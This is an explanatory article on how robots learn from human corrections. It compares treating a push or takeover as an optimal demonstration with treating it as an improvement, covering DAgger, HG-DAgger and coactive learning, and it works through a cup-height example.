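# Learning from human corrections to robots: improvements on current behavior, not optimal demonstrations

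## What a correction is and how a robot can learn from one

In learning from corrections, a person changes what a robot is doing, and the robot infers from the change how it should behave. A correction is any change a person makes to a robot's behavior while it acts or afterward. The person may push the robot's arm or say "lower". They may also take over the controls for a while, which researchers call a takeover or an intervention. In a demonstration, by contrast, the person performs the task as an example for the robot to copy.

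The method exists because people care how a robot does a job as well as whether it finishes. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a household robot that should carry a glass of water upright, without jerks and away from electronics. A robot at a grocery checkout should keep a knife well away from nearby people. Such preferences vary between users and rooms, and a programmer who does not know where the robot will work can hardly specify them all in advance.

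Researchers disagree about how much a correction reveals about these preferences. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, a study of 876 corrections from 120 people, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) point out that much earlier work treats the corrected behavior as a demonstration. But the person may only have preferred it to what the robot was doing when she stepped in.

### Pushes as disturbances

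Traditional robot controllers treat a push as a disturbance. Some resist the force and hold the arm to its planned path. Others switch to gravity compensation, in which the motors cancel the arm's weight so a person can move it freely. The most common controller for physical contact is impedance control, which Neville Hogan proposed in 1985. It makes the arm behave as though a spring and a damper connected it to its planned path, so the arm gives way under a push and moves back when the person lets go.

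With any of these controllers, the arm resumes its original behavior after the contact, as Andrea Bajcsy points out in the lecture slides *Sources of human feedback*. Shared control, in which the person and robot trade the roles of leader and follower, has the same limit. According to *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021), the user can briefly redirect the robot's motion but does not change its long-term behavior. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) argues that robots return to their original plan because their designers implicitly assume it is right.

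*Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that carries a coffee mug from a cabinet to a table. The robot holds the mug so high that it would break if dropped, so the owner pushes the arm down. Under impedance control, the arm rises again as soon as she lets go, and she has to keep pushing until the task is over. She pushed because the robot was doing something wrong, so the push is evidence about what it should have been doing.

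Suppose the robot carries a cup 0.8 m above the table and the person wants it at 0.3 m. She pushes the arm down and lets go when the cup is at 0.6 m. The robot can measure the starting and final heights, but not the height she wants, because only she knows it.

### Trajectories, features and weights

A trajectory is the sequence of positions that a robot passes through or plans to pass through. For an arm with seven joints, each position is a list of seven joint angles. The current trajectory is the one the robot was following or planning when a person corrected it, and the corrected trajectory is that path after the person's changes.

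A push acts only at one moment, so the robot usually has to fill in the rest of the corrected trajectory itself. If it moved only the point the person touched, the path would jump down there and straight back up. Losey and colleagues instead bend the planned path smoothly around the pushed point and keep the path's two ends fixed. To keep the cup example simple, assume the push lowers the whole remaining path to 0.6 m, so that each trajectory can be described by its height alone.

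A feature is a measurable aspect of a trajectory that may matter to the person, such as the cup's height above the table, its tilt or its distance from a laptop. The robot measures each feature at every position and adds up the values along the path. Weights are numbers that give how much each feature counts for the person, and the reward of a trajectory is the weights times the summed features:

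R(ξ) = θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + θ₂Φ₂(ξ) + … + θₙΦₙ(ξ)

Here ξ (xi) is the trajectory, Φ₁ to Φₙ are its summed features and θ₁ to θₙ are their weights. The robot plans the trajectory with the highest reward under its current weights. Suppose one path has a total tilt of 1 and a total closeness to the laptop of 4, while another has a tilt of 3 and a closeness of 1. If both weights are −1, the rewards are −5 and −4, so the robot takes the second path. If the weight on tilt changes to −2, the rewards become −6 and −7, so it takes the first.

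Many methods in this field use this weighted sum. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) modeled an expert as someone who maximizes a reward of this form, and Jain and colleagues score trajectories in the same way. A robot that learns the weights can apply what it learned in other situations. In an example from Losey and colleagues, a person pushes a robot closer to one table, and the robot then moves closer to a second table as well. A robot that had only stored the corrected path could not do this. However, someone usually has to choose the features beforehand, and a weighted sum may be too simple to represent what people want, which is one reason Wang and Fitzgerald learn a nonlinear function instead.

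In the cup example only height matters, and the cost of a trajectory is the squared distance between its height and the height the person wants. Cost is reward with the sign reversed. The current trajectory costs (0.8 − 0.3)² = 0.25, the corrected one costs (0.6 − 0.3)² = 0.09, and a path at 0.3 m would cost nothing. This cost fits the weighted sum. If h is the height of the path and w the wanted height, then

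−(h − w)² = −h² + 2w·h − w²

The last term is the same for every path, so it cannot affect the choice between them. Dropping it leaves a reward with two features, h² with a weight of −1 and h with a weight of 2w. The robot that plans to carry the cup at 0.8 m has a weight of 1.6 on h, while the person's weight is 0.6. The robot can learn the height she wants by learning her weight on h.

Most real pushes change several things about a robot's motion at once. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) describes a person who drags a robot arm away from a laptop. The same drag also moves the arm away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and the person could have intended any of these changes.

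### Inferring a reward from behavior

In reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward and the machine looks for behavior that earns a lot of it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behavior and infers the reward that would explain it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, identified the main difficulty, which is that many rewards fit any given behavior. For instance, if all the reward weights are zero, every trajectory is equally good, so whatever the person does counts as optimal. They therefore preferred rewards that separate the observed behavior as sharply as possible from the alternatives.

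The early algorithms took the observed behavior to be optimal, and real people make mistakes. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the problem a probabilistic form that can cope with noisy records of how people drive and find their way. Research on corrections has taken over the model of human choice behind it. In this noisy-rational model, also called Boltzmann-rational, a person usually picks good options and sometimes picks worse ones, and an option becomes exponentially more likely as its reward rises. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the probability of choosing an option c as

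P(c) = exp(β·R(c)) / [sum of exp(β·R(c′)) over all options c′]

The coefficient β measures how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 she picks at random, and at large β she almost always picks the best option. Jeon and colleagues also derive the formula as the distribution that assumes the least about a person, given that her choices come, on average, within some margin of the best reward. A wider margin means a smaller β.

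In the cup example, the person wants 0.3 m and can choose 0.8, 0.6 or 0.3 m. With a β of 10, the model gives these options probabilities of about 6%, 27% and 67%. With a β of 50, she would pick 0.3 m about 99% of the time.

The robot uses the model in reverse to infer the weights from the person's choice. For each set of weights, it calculates how probable the observed choice would have been and multiplies that by how plausible those weights seemed beforehand to get its updated belief. This calculation depends on the options the person was choosing between, which the person doesn't state. When someone compares two videos of a robot, the options are the two videos. When someone gives a demonstration, Jeon and colleagues take the options to be all the trajectories the person could have shown. The options are less clear for a physical correction, which might be a choice among all the pushes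 the person could have made, or only between the robot's path and the changed one.

The robot's conclusion can reverse depending on which heights the person could have chosen. Suppose β is still 10 and the robot considers only two possibilities, that she wants 0.3 m or that she wants 0.6 m. If she could have chosen any of the three heights, the probability of her picking 0.6 m is 48% if she wanted 0.6 m and 27% if she wanted 0.3 m, so her choice favors 0.6 m. If her only options were 0.8 and 0.6 m, those probabilities become 60% and 83%, and the same push favors 0.3 m.

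### Why people correct instead of demonstrating

A robot could avoid this puzzle if people showed it the best way to do the task, but this is hard with a robot arm. Jain and colleagues, who worked with two robots that each have a pair of seven-joint arms, explain that a demonstrator must give the configuration of the entire arm at each moment, not just the position of the hand, and that these configurations have to fit together in space and time. In *Learning from Human Directional Corrections*, Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020) add that a demonstration is normally given only once, and if it is too poor or uninformative, someone has to collect the data again and retrain the robot.

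A correction requires much less of the user than an optimal demonstration, because it only has to improve on the robot's current behavior. On one of the robots in Jain and colleagues' work, taking hold of the wrist makes the arm feel weightless, and the user can then move a single point of the planned path. In one case, the plan took a knife too close to a flower, and the user moved only the point that was wrong. Jain and colleagues compare this with web search, where hardly anyone could name the best page for a query, but most people can tell which of the results on the screen is better.

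Studies of novices support the first half of this argument, that demonstrating is difficult, better than the second. In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) had eight people teach a robot arm three tasks by hand-guiding, by joystick and by hand gestures. All eight found hand-guiding the easiest, but when the robot replayed the hand-guided motions, it succeeded 88% of the time at picking up a peg, 83% at touching a point with a probe and only 58% at wrapping a cable around a fixture. Most failures came from problems such as slipped grips and poor alignment. Few came from misunderstanding the goal, which suggests that people can know exactly what they want and still demonstrate it badly. The study did not test corrections.

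Akgun, Cakmak and colleagues (2012), in *Trajectories and Keyframes for Kinesthetic Teaching*, came closer to a direct comparison. They asked 34 students without robotics experience to teach a humanoid robot tasks such as stacking a block or closing a box. When participants guided the arm through the whole motion, 46% succeeded. When they instead edited individual points of a ready-made motion that narrowly failed, such as a reach that missed its target by a few centimeters, 64% succeeded. Only 27% succeeded when they built a motion from individual points from scratch, so having something to improve on seems to have helped. But only 22 of the students reached the editing task, and they always did it last, so practice may explain part of the gain.

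### What the push to 0.6 m could mean

If people correct robots because they cannot easily produce the ideal motion, where a push ends may not be where they want the robot to stay. The robot registers the same push whether the person with the cup stopped at 0.6 m because the arm was stiff, because she expected the robot to infer the rest, or because 0.6 m seemed good enough.

What the robot should conclude about the cup depends on what its designers take a correction to be. A learning formula does not settle this. Bajcsy and colleagues derived a rule for adjusting the weights after a push and found that it matches one older method if the corrected trajectory counts as a new demonstration, and another if it counts as the old path with one point improved. There are three main readings. On the demonstration reading, the person has shown the best height or something close to it, so the robot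 should carry the cup at about 0.6 m. On the improvement reading, which Jain and colleagues adopt, the correction shows only that 0.6 m is better than 0.8 m. On the direction reading, which Jin and colleagues propose, it shows that the cup should go lower than 0.8 m but not how much lower.

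## The case for treating a correction as a demonstration

If a correction is a demonstration, the robot should copy what the person does during it. The main argument for this view comes from imitation learning, in which a machine learns to act by predicting what an expert would do. Most robots trained this way learn a policy, a rule that turns each observation into an action, rather than a reward or weights. Policies trained only on demonstrations tend to fail in a way that more demonstrations of the same kind do little to fix, and corrections offered a remedy.

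### Why copied policies drift

The simplest form of imitation learning is behavior cloning. An expert performs the task while the robot records what it observes and what the expert does at each moment, and a standard learning algorithm fits a policy to these pairs. Such algorithms assume that the examples are independent and that new cases will resemble the old ones. Neither assumption holds for a robot, because its actions affect what it observes next. If a driving policy steers slightly too far to the left, the car ends up nearer the edge of the road than the expert ever drove. The recordings don't show what to do there, so the policy will probably make another mistake and take the car even further out.

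Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state how bad this can get. Suppose that a task lasts T steps, that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the policy departs from the expert's action with probability ε in the situations the expert visits. Then

cost of the policy ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε

One factor of T is the number of steps at which the policy can first go wrong, and the other is the number of steps that a single mistake can spoil. With an ε of 0.1%, the extra cost can reach 10 in a task of 100 steps and 40 in a task of 200. The cost does grow this fast for some tasks, so no proof could improve the bound.

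### DAgger

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It collects the expert's actions in the situations that the robot's own policy leads to:

1. The expert performs the task, and the robot trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. The robot runs this policy and records the situations it gets into, including the bad ones.
3. For each of these situations, the expert gives the action they would have taken.
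4. The robot adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. The robot repeats steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds and keeps the policy that performs best in a final check.

The expert's action in step 3 is only a label, so the robot need not carry it out. In a variant, the expert controls the robot at randomly chosen steps, and the share of these steps shrinks each round. Early policies make many mistakes that later ones will not, so some expert control keeps the robot from filling its records with situations it will never see again.

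The guarantee for DAgger depends on how well the expert can recover. Let ε now be the policy's error rate in the situations that the policy itself visits, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. The proof starts with the expert in control for the whole task and hands the steps over to the policy one at a time. Each handover adds at most uε, and there are T of them:

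cost of the policy ≤ cost of the expert + uTε

The full result for DAgger adds a constant and requires the number of rounds to grow roughly in proportion to uT. If u is 3 and ε is again 0.1%, the main term is 0.3 for 100 steps and 0.6 for 200, so it grows in proportion to the length of the task. But u is small only if the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps. If a single mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, and the main term again grows quadratically.

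Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track. A person supplied the steering, and each round added one lap of data. Behavior cloning did not improve with more laps, because the person's laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. After 15 rounds, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off. In a second test, with the game *Super Mario Bros.*, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so its recordings never showed how to get free. DAgger collected those situations, and its policies learned to escape. The expert in that test was a planning program with access to the game's internal state, so its labels were close to optimal, which a person's may not be.

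Later theory has weakened the mathematical part of the argument. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that plain copying can also achieve linear growth if it uses the logarithmic loss, which penalizes a policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. This result assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, that the robot uses one policy for every step, and that the robot's class of policies includes the expert's. Under these conditions, no method that queries the expert during the robot's own runs can do better without further assumptions. Foster and colleagues still expect such methods to help in practice and consider existing theory too coarse to explain why. Experiments like the one with the kart are therefore the better evidence for collecting corrections.

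Both theories guarantee that the robot will do nearly as well as the expert it copies, but not that the expert does the task well.

### Letting the person decide when to take over

DAgger is awkward for human experts. A driver labeling actions turns a steering wheel that may affect the car only some of the time, or not at all. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that this spoils the labels, because people steer by watching how the vehicle responds. Intermittent control feels like a delay in the steering, and drivers who sense they have lost control tend to overcorrect.

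In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the person decides who is in control. The robot runs its policy until the person sees it entering a dangerous situation. The person then takes over, keeps control until the robot is safe and hands control back. The robot records the person's actions only during these takeovers, adds them to its dataset and trains a new policy on all the data. It therefore imitates the person's recoveries and learns nothing directly from the periods when the person only watched.

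It does use the moment of the takeover to estimate which situations are dangerous. Each time the person steps in, the robot logs how much the several neural networks that make up its policy disagree. It then calculates a danger threshold from the later entries. In simulation, a policy that started in situations below the threshold had about a twelfth of the collision rate of one that started above it.

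In the main experiment, a car wove between stationary cars on a two-lane road. HG-DAgger, DAgger and behavior cloning all started from a policy cloned from 10,000 expert actions, then received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other two. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the driver had less control, and Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent delay had begun to distort the driver's labels. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that these counts are too small to establish much. They also warn that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where a person cannot recognize danger and react quickly.

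### Large robot models trained on takeovers

Imitating takeovers is now a common way to improve vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These models usually learn from a large body of demonstrations first and then need further training for a particular job. A prominent example is Physical Intelligence's π∗0.6, which Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (*π∗0.6*, 2025) trained to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes.

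The RECAP method combines takeovers with the robot's own practice. The robot attempts a task many times, and an expert operator watches some of the attempts and can take over. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure. From these marks, a second network learns to estimate how many steps remain before the task succeeds. The robot uses these estimates to calculate each action's advantage, meaning how much better or worse the attempt went after that action than the network had estimated. During training, every action comes with the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". When the robot later works alone, it receives the positive text, so it produces the kind of action that had this label.

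Actions from a takeover always get the positive label, without any calculation of their advantage. Amin and colleagues call this choice "reasonable if we assume that human experts always provide good corrective actions". A positive advantage means only that an action was better than usual, which is closer to the improvement reading. But training teaches the model to reproduce actions with the positive label, including takeover actions that, by the robot's own estimate, made things worse.

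Amin and colleagues acknowledge in the same paper that this assumption has limits. Taking over disrupts the task, and even expert operators vary in quality and cannot improve subtle things such as overall speed. The method therefore uses takeovers to fix large mistakes and the robot's own attempts to refine the rest.

With the full method, the robot completed more than twice as many tasks per hour for both espresso and varied laundry, and failures fell by about half. Output also doubled for box assembly, which used 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with takeovers in each of two rounds. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the takeovers, because the robot also did well without them on other tasks. Its output on a simpler laundry task rose by 50% over two rounds, and it reached 97% success in a test of whether it could learn to fold a shirt with the collar facing up.

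*SOP* (2026), from the robot maker AgiBot, gives more direct support for copying. Ten two-armed robots sent their experience to a central computer, which kept retraining one shared model and sending it back to them. With HG-DAgger, the robots succeeded 94% to 98% of the time at grocery restocking, laundry folding and box assembly. HG-DAgger outperformed RECAP on the same system, and the gap was largest in restocking, where the robots had to handle hundreds of different products. RECAP has to learn to judge progress for all of them, while HG-DAgger copies the operator and doesn't need to judge progress.

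The same project compared corrections with extra demonstrations. Another 80 hours of demonstrations raised a model's success rate only from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of running the robots with corrections raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. The three hours are clock time and may amount to several times as many robot-hours, but the difference is still large. The result also fits the original argument for DAgger, since a person giving demonstrations cannot know in advance which mistakes the robot will make.

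Another AgiBot project, *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), found a different ranking. Its method stores takeovers alongside the robots' own actions and judges both by whether the attempt succeeded, so an operator's action gets no special credit. On four tasks that take three to five minutes, such as brewing tea, it scored 0.91 out of 1, against 0.77 for RECAP and 0.73 for HG-DAgger. The result shows that a large model can make good use of takeovers without assuming that they are right. It does not show that copying takeovers caused HG-DAgger's lower score, because the new method also learned from failed attempts, while the version of HG-DAgger tested used only successful ones.

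Other recent systems keep the assumption but change how they collect or use the data. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), on humanoid robots for shops, adopts the RECAP rule that human corrections count as positive regardless of their estimated advantage. In *SteerUMI* (2026), people record corrective demonstrations with handheld devices, without running a robot. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) deals with models that users can access only through an interface and cannot retrain. When an operator takes over, the system saves only the states at the start and end of the takeover and includes both in the model's next input. Two or three takeovers often stopped most failures of the same type, but the system still could not handle fine movements that need continuous correction.

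All of these methods depend on people's time. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which trained a policy on up to 96 robots at once, argues that it is hard to increase the supply of expert corrections as the number of robots grows. When one of its robots fails, the system searches the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments and uses those as examples instead. People still have to reset the scene and mark each attempt as a success or failure.

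### When the assumption is reasonable

The operators in these projects are usually trained, and they have full control of the robot while they correct it. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa, 2021) describes DAgger as very effective when the teacher can supply actions without error, but notes that this can be difficult even for experts. It cites a study of assembly work in which people's skill with their own hands had almost no relation to their skill at guiding a robot through the same job. So an operator needs practice with the robot as well as knowledge of the task.

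Even when the operator has full control, some recorded movements may not be worth copying. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*, worked with robot hands that have 20 joints each and follow the pose of the operator's own hand. If the two poses differ when the operator takes over, the robot's fingers jump, and the recording may begin with the robot's hand and the operator's coming into alignment. A robot that copied this would learn a movement unrelated to the task. Zhu and colleagues therefore move the robot back to a point before the failure, show the operator both poses so that the operator can match them, and blend from the robot's commands to the operator's over two seconds. After the complete training process, which also included reinforcement learning, the robot succeeded in all 20 trials on each of five tasks.

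The part of the recording before a takeover needs similar care. *RePO-VLA* (2026) compares a version of DAgger that keeps the whole attempt with one that keeps only the expert's part, and warns against treating the movements that caused the failure as expert behavior. So even if a correction is treated as a demonstration, someone has to decide which part of the recording is the demonstration.

Whether a correction can be treated as a demonstration also depends on the task. When a gripper has missed a shirt and has to go back and close on the cloth, or a car drifting off the road has to return to it, most competent operators would do much the same thing, and anyone can see when the recovery is complete. But the right height for a cup depends on the person, and nothing about the arm or the table marks where she should stop pushing.

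### What the robot concludes about the cup

A robot that copies actions never has to represent what the person wants. For a robot that learns weights, the demonstration reading becomes a statement about probability. Jeon and colleagues give the probability that a person with the weights θ demonstrates the trajectory ξ_D as

P(ξ_D | θ) = exp(β·R(ξ_D)) / [sum of exp(β·R(ξ)) over all trajectories ξ]

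This is the noisy-rational model with every possible trajectory among the options. Under a given set of weights, each alternative that earns at least as much reward as ξ_D makes the denominator larger and the demonstration less probable, even if ξ_D itself earns a high reward. The robot therefore favors weights that rank ξ_D above everything else the person could have shown. If the robot assumes the person is perfectly reliable, the formula reduces to the constraints R(ξ_D) ≥ R(ξ) for every trajectory ξ. Maximum margin planning, an older method, also looks for weights that rank the demonstration first. Bajcsy and colleagues' rule matches this method when the corrected trajectory is treated as a demonstration.

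Suppose the robot treats the pushed path at 0.6 m as the demonstration. The options are then all heights, and for simplicity we can ignore the limits set by the table and the arm's reach. Since the cost of a path at height h is (h − w)² when the person wants height w, the denominator comes out the same for every w. The probability of the push is therefore proportional to

exp(−β(0.6 − w)²)

This is highest when w is 0.6 m. If the robot considered all heights equally plausible beforehand, its new belief is a bell curve centered on 0.6 m, and β determines only the curve's width. The more reliable the designers assume the person is, the higher they set β, and the less probable the robot considers the height she really wants, 0.3 m. With a β of 10, 0.3 m is 41% as probable as 0.6 m, and with a β of 50 it is about 1% as probable. If they assume she is perfectly reliable, only 0.6 m satisfies all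 the constraints, and the robot rules out 0.3 m.

Comparing the pushed path with nearby paths shows the mistake. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) uses such comparisons to learn from demonstrations, which it assumes are nearly optimal. The robot generates variations on each demonstration and learns a reward that scores the original higher. If it did this with the pushed path, it would learn that 0.6 m is better than 0.55 m, although this person's cost is 0.09 at 0.6 m and only 0.0625 at 0.55 m. The method treats corrections separately, on the grounds that a person who corrects a robot fixes only a snippet of its motion.

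Narrowing the options to the pushes a person can make does not help. Jeon and colleagues model a physical correction as a choice among all possible pushes. In the cup example, a push can end at any height, so choosing a push is the same as choosing a height, and the robot again settles on 0.6 m.

A robot that copies the push still serves the person better than one that returns to 0.8 m, because it will carry the next cup at 0.6 m without another push. But its estimate of the best height is now 0.6 m, so it won't go lower by itself. If she then pushes the cup down to 0.45 m, the robot treats the two pushes as equally good demonstrations of the height she wants. Its best estimate becomes their average, 0.525 m, so it raises the cup above where she just left it.

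## The case for treating a correction as an improvement on current behavior

On the improvement reading, the robot has no reason to raise the cup after the second push. The first push means that 0.6 m is better than 0.8 m, the second means that 0.45 m is better than 0.6 m, and the two comparisons are compatible. If w is the height she wants and the cost is again the squared distance from it, the first comparison is

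(0.6 − w)² < (0.8 − w)²

This holds for every w below 0.7 m, the midpoint of the two heights. The second push lowers the limit to 0.525 m. The robot's best estimate was also 0.525 m when it treated the pushes as demonstrations, but here that is only an upper limit, so the height she wants, 0.3 m, remains possible.

The drawback is that each push is consistent with a wide range of heights. The main argument for accepting this is mathematical. A robot given only improvements can learn at the same rate as one given perfect demonstrations, as long as the improvements are not too small.

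### Coactive learning

The argument comes from research on search engines. In *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) describe a system that repeatedly receives a task and proposes a result, and a user who responds each time with a somewhat better one. For example, someone who clicks the second and fourth results on a search page has in effect suggested a ranking with those two at the top. That ranking is probably better than the original but unlikely to be the best possible. Similarly, a customer who ignores a recommended film and rents another has shown which of the two she prefers, though she may have missed a third she would have liked more.

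To check that clicks reveal improvements, Shivaswamy and Joachims used records of 16 students who had answered ten questions with Google. They moved every result that a student clicked to the top of the ranking, then compared the new ranking with the original using relevance judgments from five other people. The new ranking was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. In most of the remaining cases the student had clicked only the top result or nothing, so the ranking stayed the same. Clicks were similarly reliable among students who had received Google's results in reverse order or with the first two swapped.

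The theory needs a measure of how much a correction improves things, and it uses regret. The regret of a trajectory is the reward of the best possible trajectory minus its own, both by the person's true reward. A correction is α-informative if it removes at least a fraction α of the regret:

R(ξ_C) − R(ξ_R) ≥ α·[R(ξ*) − R(ξ_R)]

Here ξ_R is the robot's current trajectory, ξ_C is the corrected one, ξ* is the best one, and α is greater than 0 and at most 1, with 1 for a perfect demonstration. In the cup example, the first push lowers the cost from 0.25 to 0.09. This removes 0.16 of the 0.25, so α is 0.64. The push covers only 40% of the distance to 0.3 m, but the cost grows with the square of the distance, so the first part of the move reduces it most.

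Real people don't reach a fixed α every time, and some corrections make things worse. Shivaswamy and Joachims allow for this by subtracting a slack term δ, as large as each correction requires, from the right-hand side of the inequality. With enough slack, the inequality can describe feedback of any quality, but more slack weakens the guarantee. In another version, the inequality only has to hold on average over the responses a person might give. The robot can learn without values for α or δ, which appear only in the analysis.

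### The preference perceptron

The learning rule for this setting is called the preference perceptron. After each correction, the robot changes its weights as follows:

new weights = old weights + η·[Φ(ξ_C) − Φ(ξ_R)]

Φ is the list of summed features and η (eta) is the step size. A feature's weight rises if the corrected trajectory has more of that feature than the current one, and falls if it has less. Losey and colleagues call this the all-at-once update because it changes the weight of every feature that the correction altered. They also propose a one-at-a-time version that changes only one weight.

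For the cup, we can keep the weight on h² at −1 and let the robot learn the weight on h, which starts at 1.6. The first push lowers h by 0.2 m. With a step size of 2, the weight falls to 1.2, and the robot plans to carry the cup at 0.6 m. The second push, from 0.6 to 0.45 m, lowers the weight to 0.9, and the robot now plans to stay at 0.45 m instead of going back up.

The difference grows with more pushes. Suppose each push covers 40% of the remaining distance to 0.3 m, as the first one did. After five pushes, this robot carries the cup at 0.34 m. A robot that treats the pushes as equally good demonstrations and averages them is still at 0.47 m, because the early pushes ended higher and raise the average.

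Shivaswamy and Joachims use a step size of 1, start all the weights at zero and prove the following bound for T rounds:

average regret ≤ (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_T)/(αT) + 2B‖θ*‖/(α√T)

The person's true weights are θ*, and ‖θ*‖ is their length, the square root of the sum of their squares. B is the maximum length of the feature vector. If every correction is α-informative without slack, the first term disappears and the bound on average regret shrinks toward zero in proportion to 1/√T, so four times as many rounds halve it.

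If the slack persists, some regret can remain however long the robot learns. For example, a person may stop correcting the robot because the cup is low enough, even though she would like it a little lower. The robot then has no further comparisons to learn from, and the guarantee still holds if it keeps the cup at that height.

The proof is short. Write ΔΦ for the change in features that a correction makes, Φ(ξ_C) − Φ(ξ_R).

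1. The robot's weights grow slowly. An update adds 2θ·ΔΦ + ‖ΔΦ‖² to their squared length, where θ·ΔΦ is the sum of each weight times the change in its feature. The robot chose its current trajectory because no other scores higher under θ, so θ·ΔΦ is zero or negative. The other term is at most (2B)². After T rounds, the squared length is therefore at most 4B²T, and the length is at most 2B√T.
2. Now multiply each of the robot's weights by the person's true weight for the same feature and add up the products. Each correction raises this sum by θ*·ΔΦ, which is exactly the amount by which it improves the person's reward. After T rounds, the sum equals the total improvement from all the corrections.
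3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, such a sum can't exceed the product of the two lengths. The total improvement is therefore at most 2B√T·‖θ*‖.
4. The total improvement is also at least α times the total regret, minus the total slack. Combining this with step 3 and dividing by αT gives the bound.

If the robot's mistakes stayed equally bad, α-informative corrections would keep producing equally large improvements, and the total improvement would grow in proportion to T. By Step 3, the total can grow no faster than in proportion to √T, so the mistakes must become smaller on average.

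The proof does not require the corrected trajectory to be the best one. Perfect demonstrations are the case where α is 1. Corrections that remove only half of the regret double the bound, but the regret still shrinks at the same rate.

Shivaswamy and Joachims also show that no method can guarantee a faster rate in general. Their example has T tasks, each with two possible answers and a feature that matters in no other task, so nothing learned in one task helps with the next. For any sequence of answers a learner gives, there are true weights that make all of them wrong. If the weights are equal in size and the weight vector has length 1, each weight is 1/√T in size and each mistake adds 2/√T to the total regret. So even when the user supplies the correct answer every time, the average regret is still proportional to 1/√T, the same rate that small improvements achieve.

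In practice, weak corrections may increase regret less than the bound suggests. On a Yahoo dataset of search results, the system had more regret with a simulated user whose α was 0.1 than with one whose α was 1, but the difference was much smaller than the tenfold gap in the bounds. One reason is that a user who only has to remove a tenth of the regret often removes more. When the feedback instead came from human relevance ratings, which no set of weights could fit perfectly, the regret leveled off above zero, as the theory predicts.

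### Local changes, robot arms and edited text

For some problems, neither the machine nor the person can find the best solution. *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving* (Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli, 2014) extended the theory to experts who make only a series of small changes. Each change must raise the reward by at least a fixed amount κ, and the expert stops when no such change is left. The machine only needs a plan that no single small change would improve under its current weights.

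This version of the theory measures the expert's effort, the number of changes per problem, instead of regret. For the ordinary preference perceptron, the average effort is at most 2B‖θ*‖/(κ√T). Goetschalckx and colleagues also propose setting the step size to the number of changes the expert made, so that the robot learns more from plans that needed more changes. The bound then becomes 4B²‖θ*‖²/(κ²T), so the expert makes at most 4B²‖θ*‖²/κ² changes in total, however long the system runs. These bounds assume that the expert judges improvements correctly and that a weighted sum can express what the expert wants.

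In most of Goetschalckx and colleagues' simulated tests, such as planning a salesperson's tour, the effort-based step size worked best. It did worse when the first few problems needed many changes, probably because these caused a large jump in the weights that later, smaller corrections were slow to refine. They also tried rules that always change the weights enough to agree with the latest correction. These rules performed worst overall, probably because they also fit errors in the feedback. So even if a robot treats a correction only as an improvement, it shouldn't always change its weights enough to agree with the latest one.

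Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, applied coactive learning to robot arms, using a two-armed robot and 16 grocery checkout tasks. Their later work added a second robot and 35 household tasks. Users could move a point on the planned path, or look through several paths on a screen and click the first one that was better than the path the robot ranked highest. The chosen path isn't necessarily good, since all the paths shown may be poor.

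The features in this work include pairs of object properties, such as a liquid near something electronic, so a robot corrected for carrying water over a laptop can learn to be careful with other electronic devices. Jain and colleagues found that with new objects and surroundings, a robot already trained on similar tasks ranked trajectories better from the start than one without that training. The second robot caught up as it received more feedback.

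Researchers have since applied the same idea to language models. Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, point out that users give feedback whenever they edit a model's draft. The edited text is usually not an ideal answer, but coactive learning only requires it to be better than the draft. A system could also adapt to each user, since each person's edits are available separately. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) considers edits as preferences, as examples for supervised training and as a source of reward. The first two correspond closely to reading a push on a robot as an improvement and as a demonstration, respectively.

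### Deriving the rule from a push

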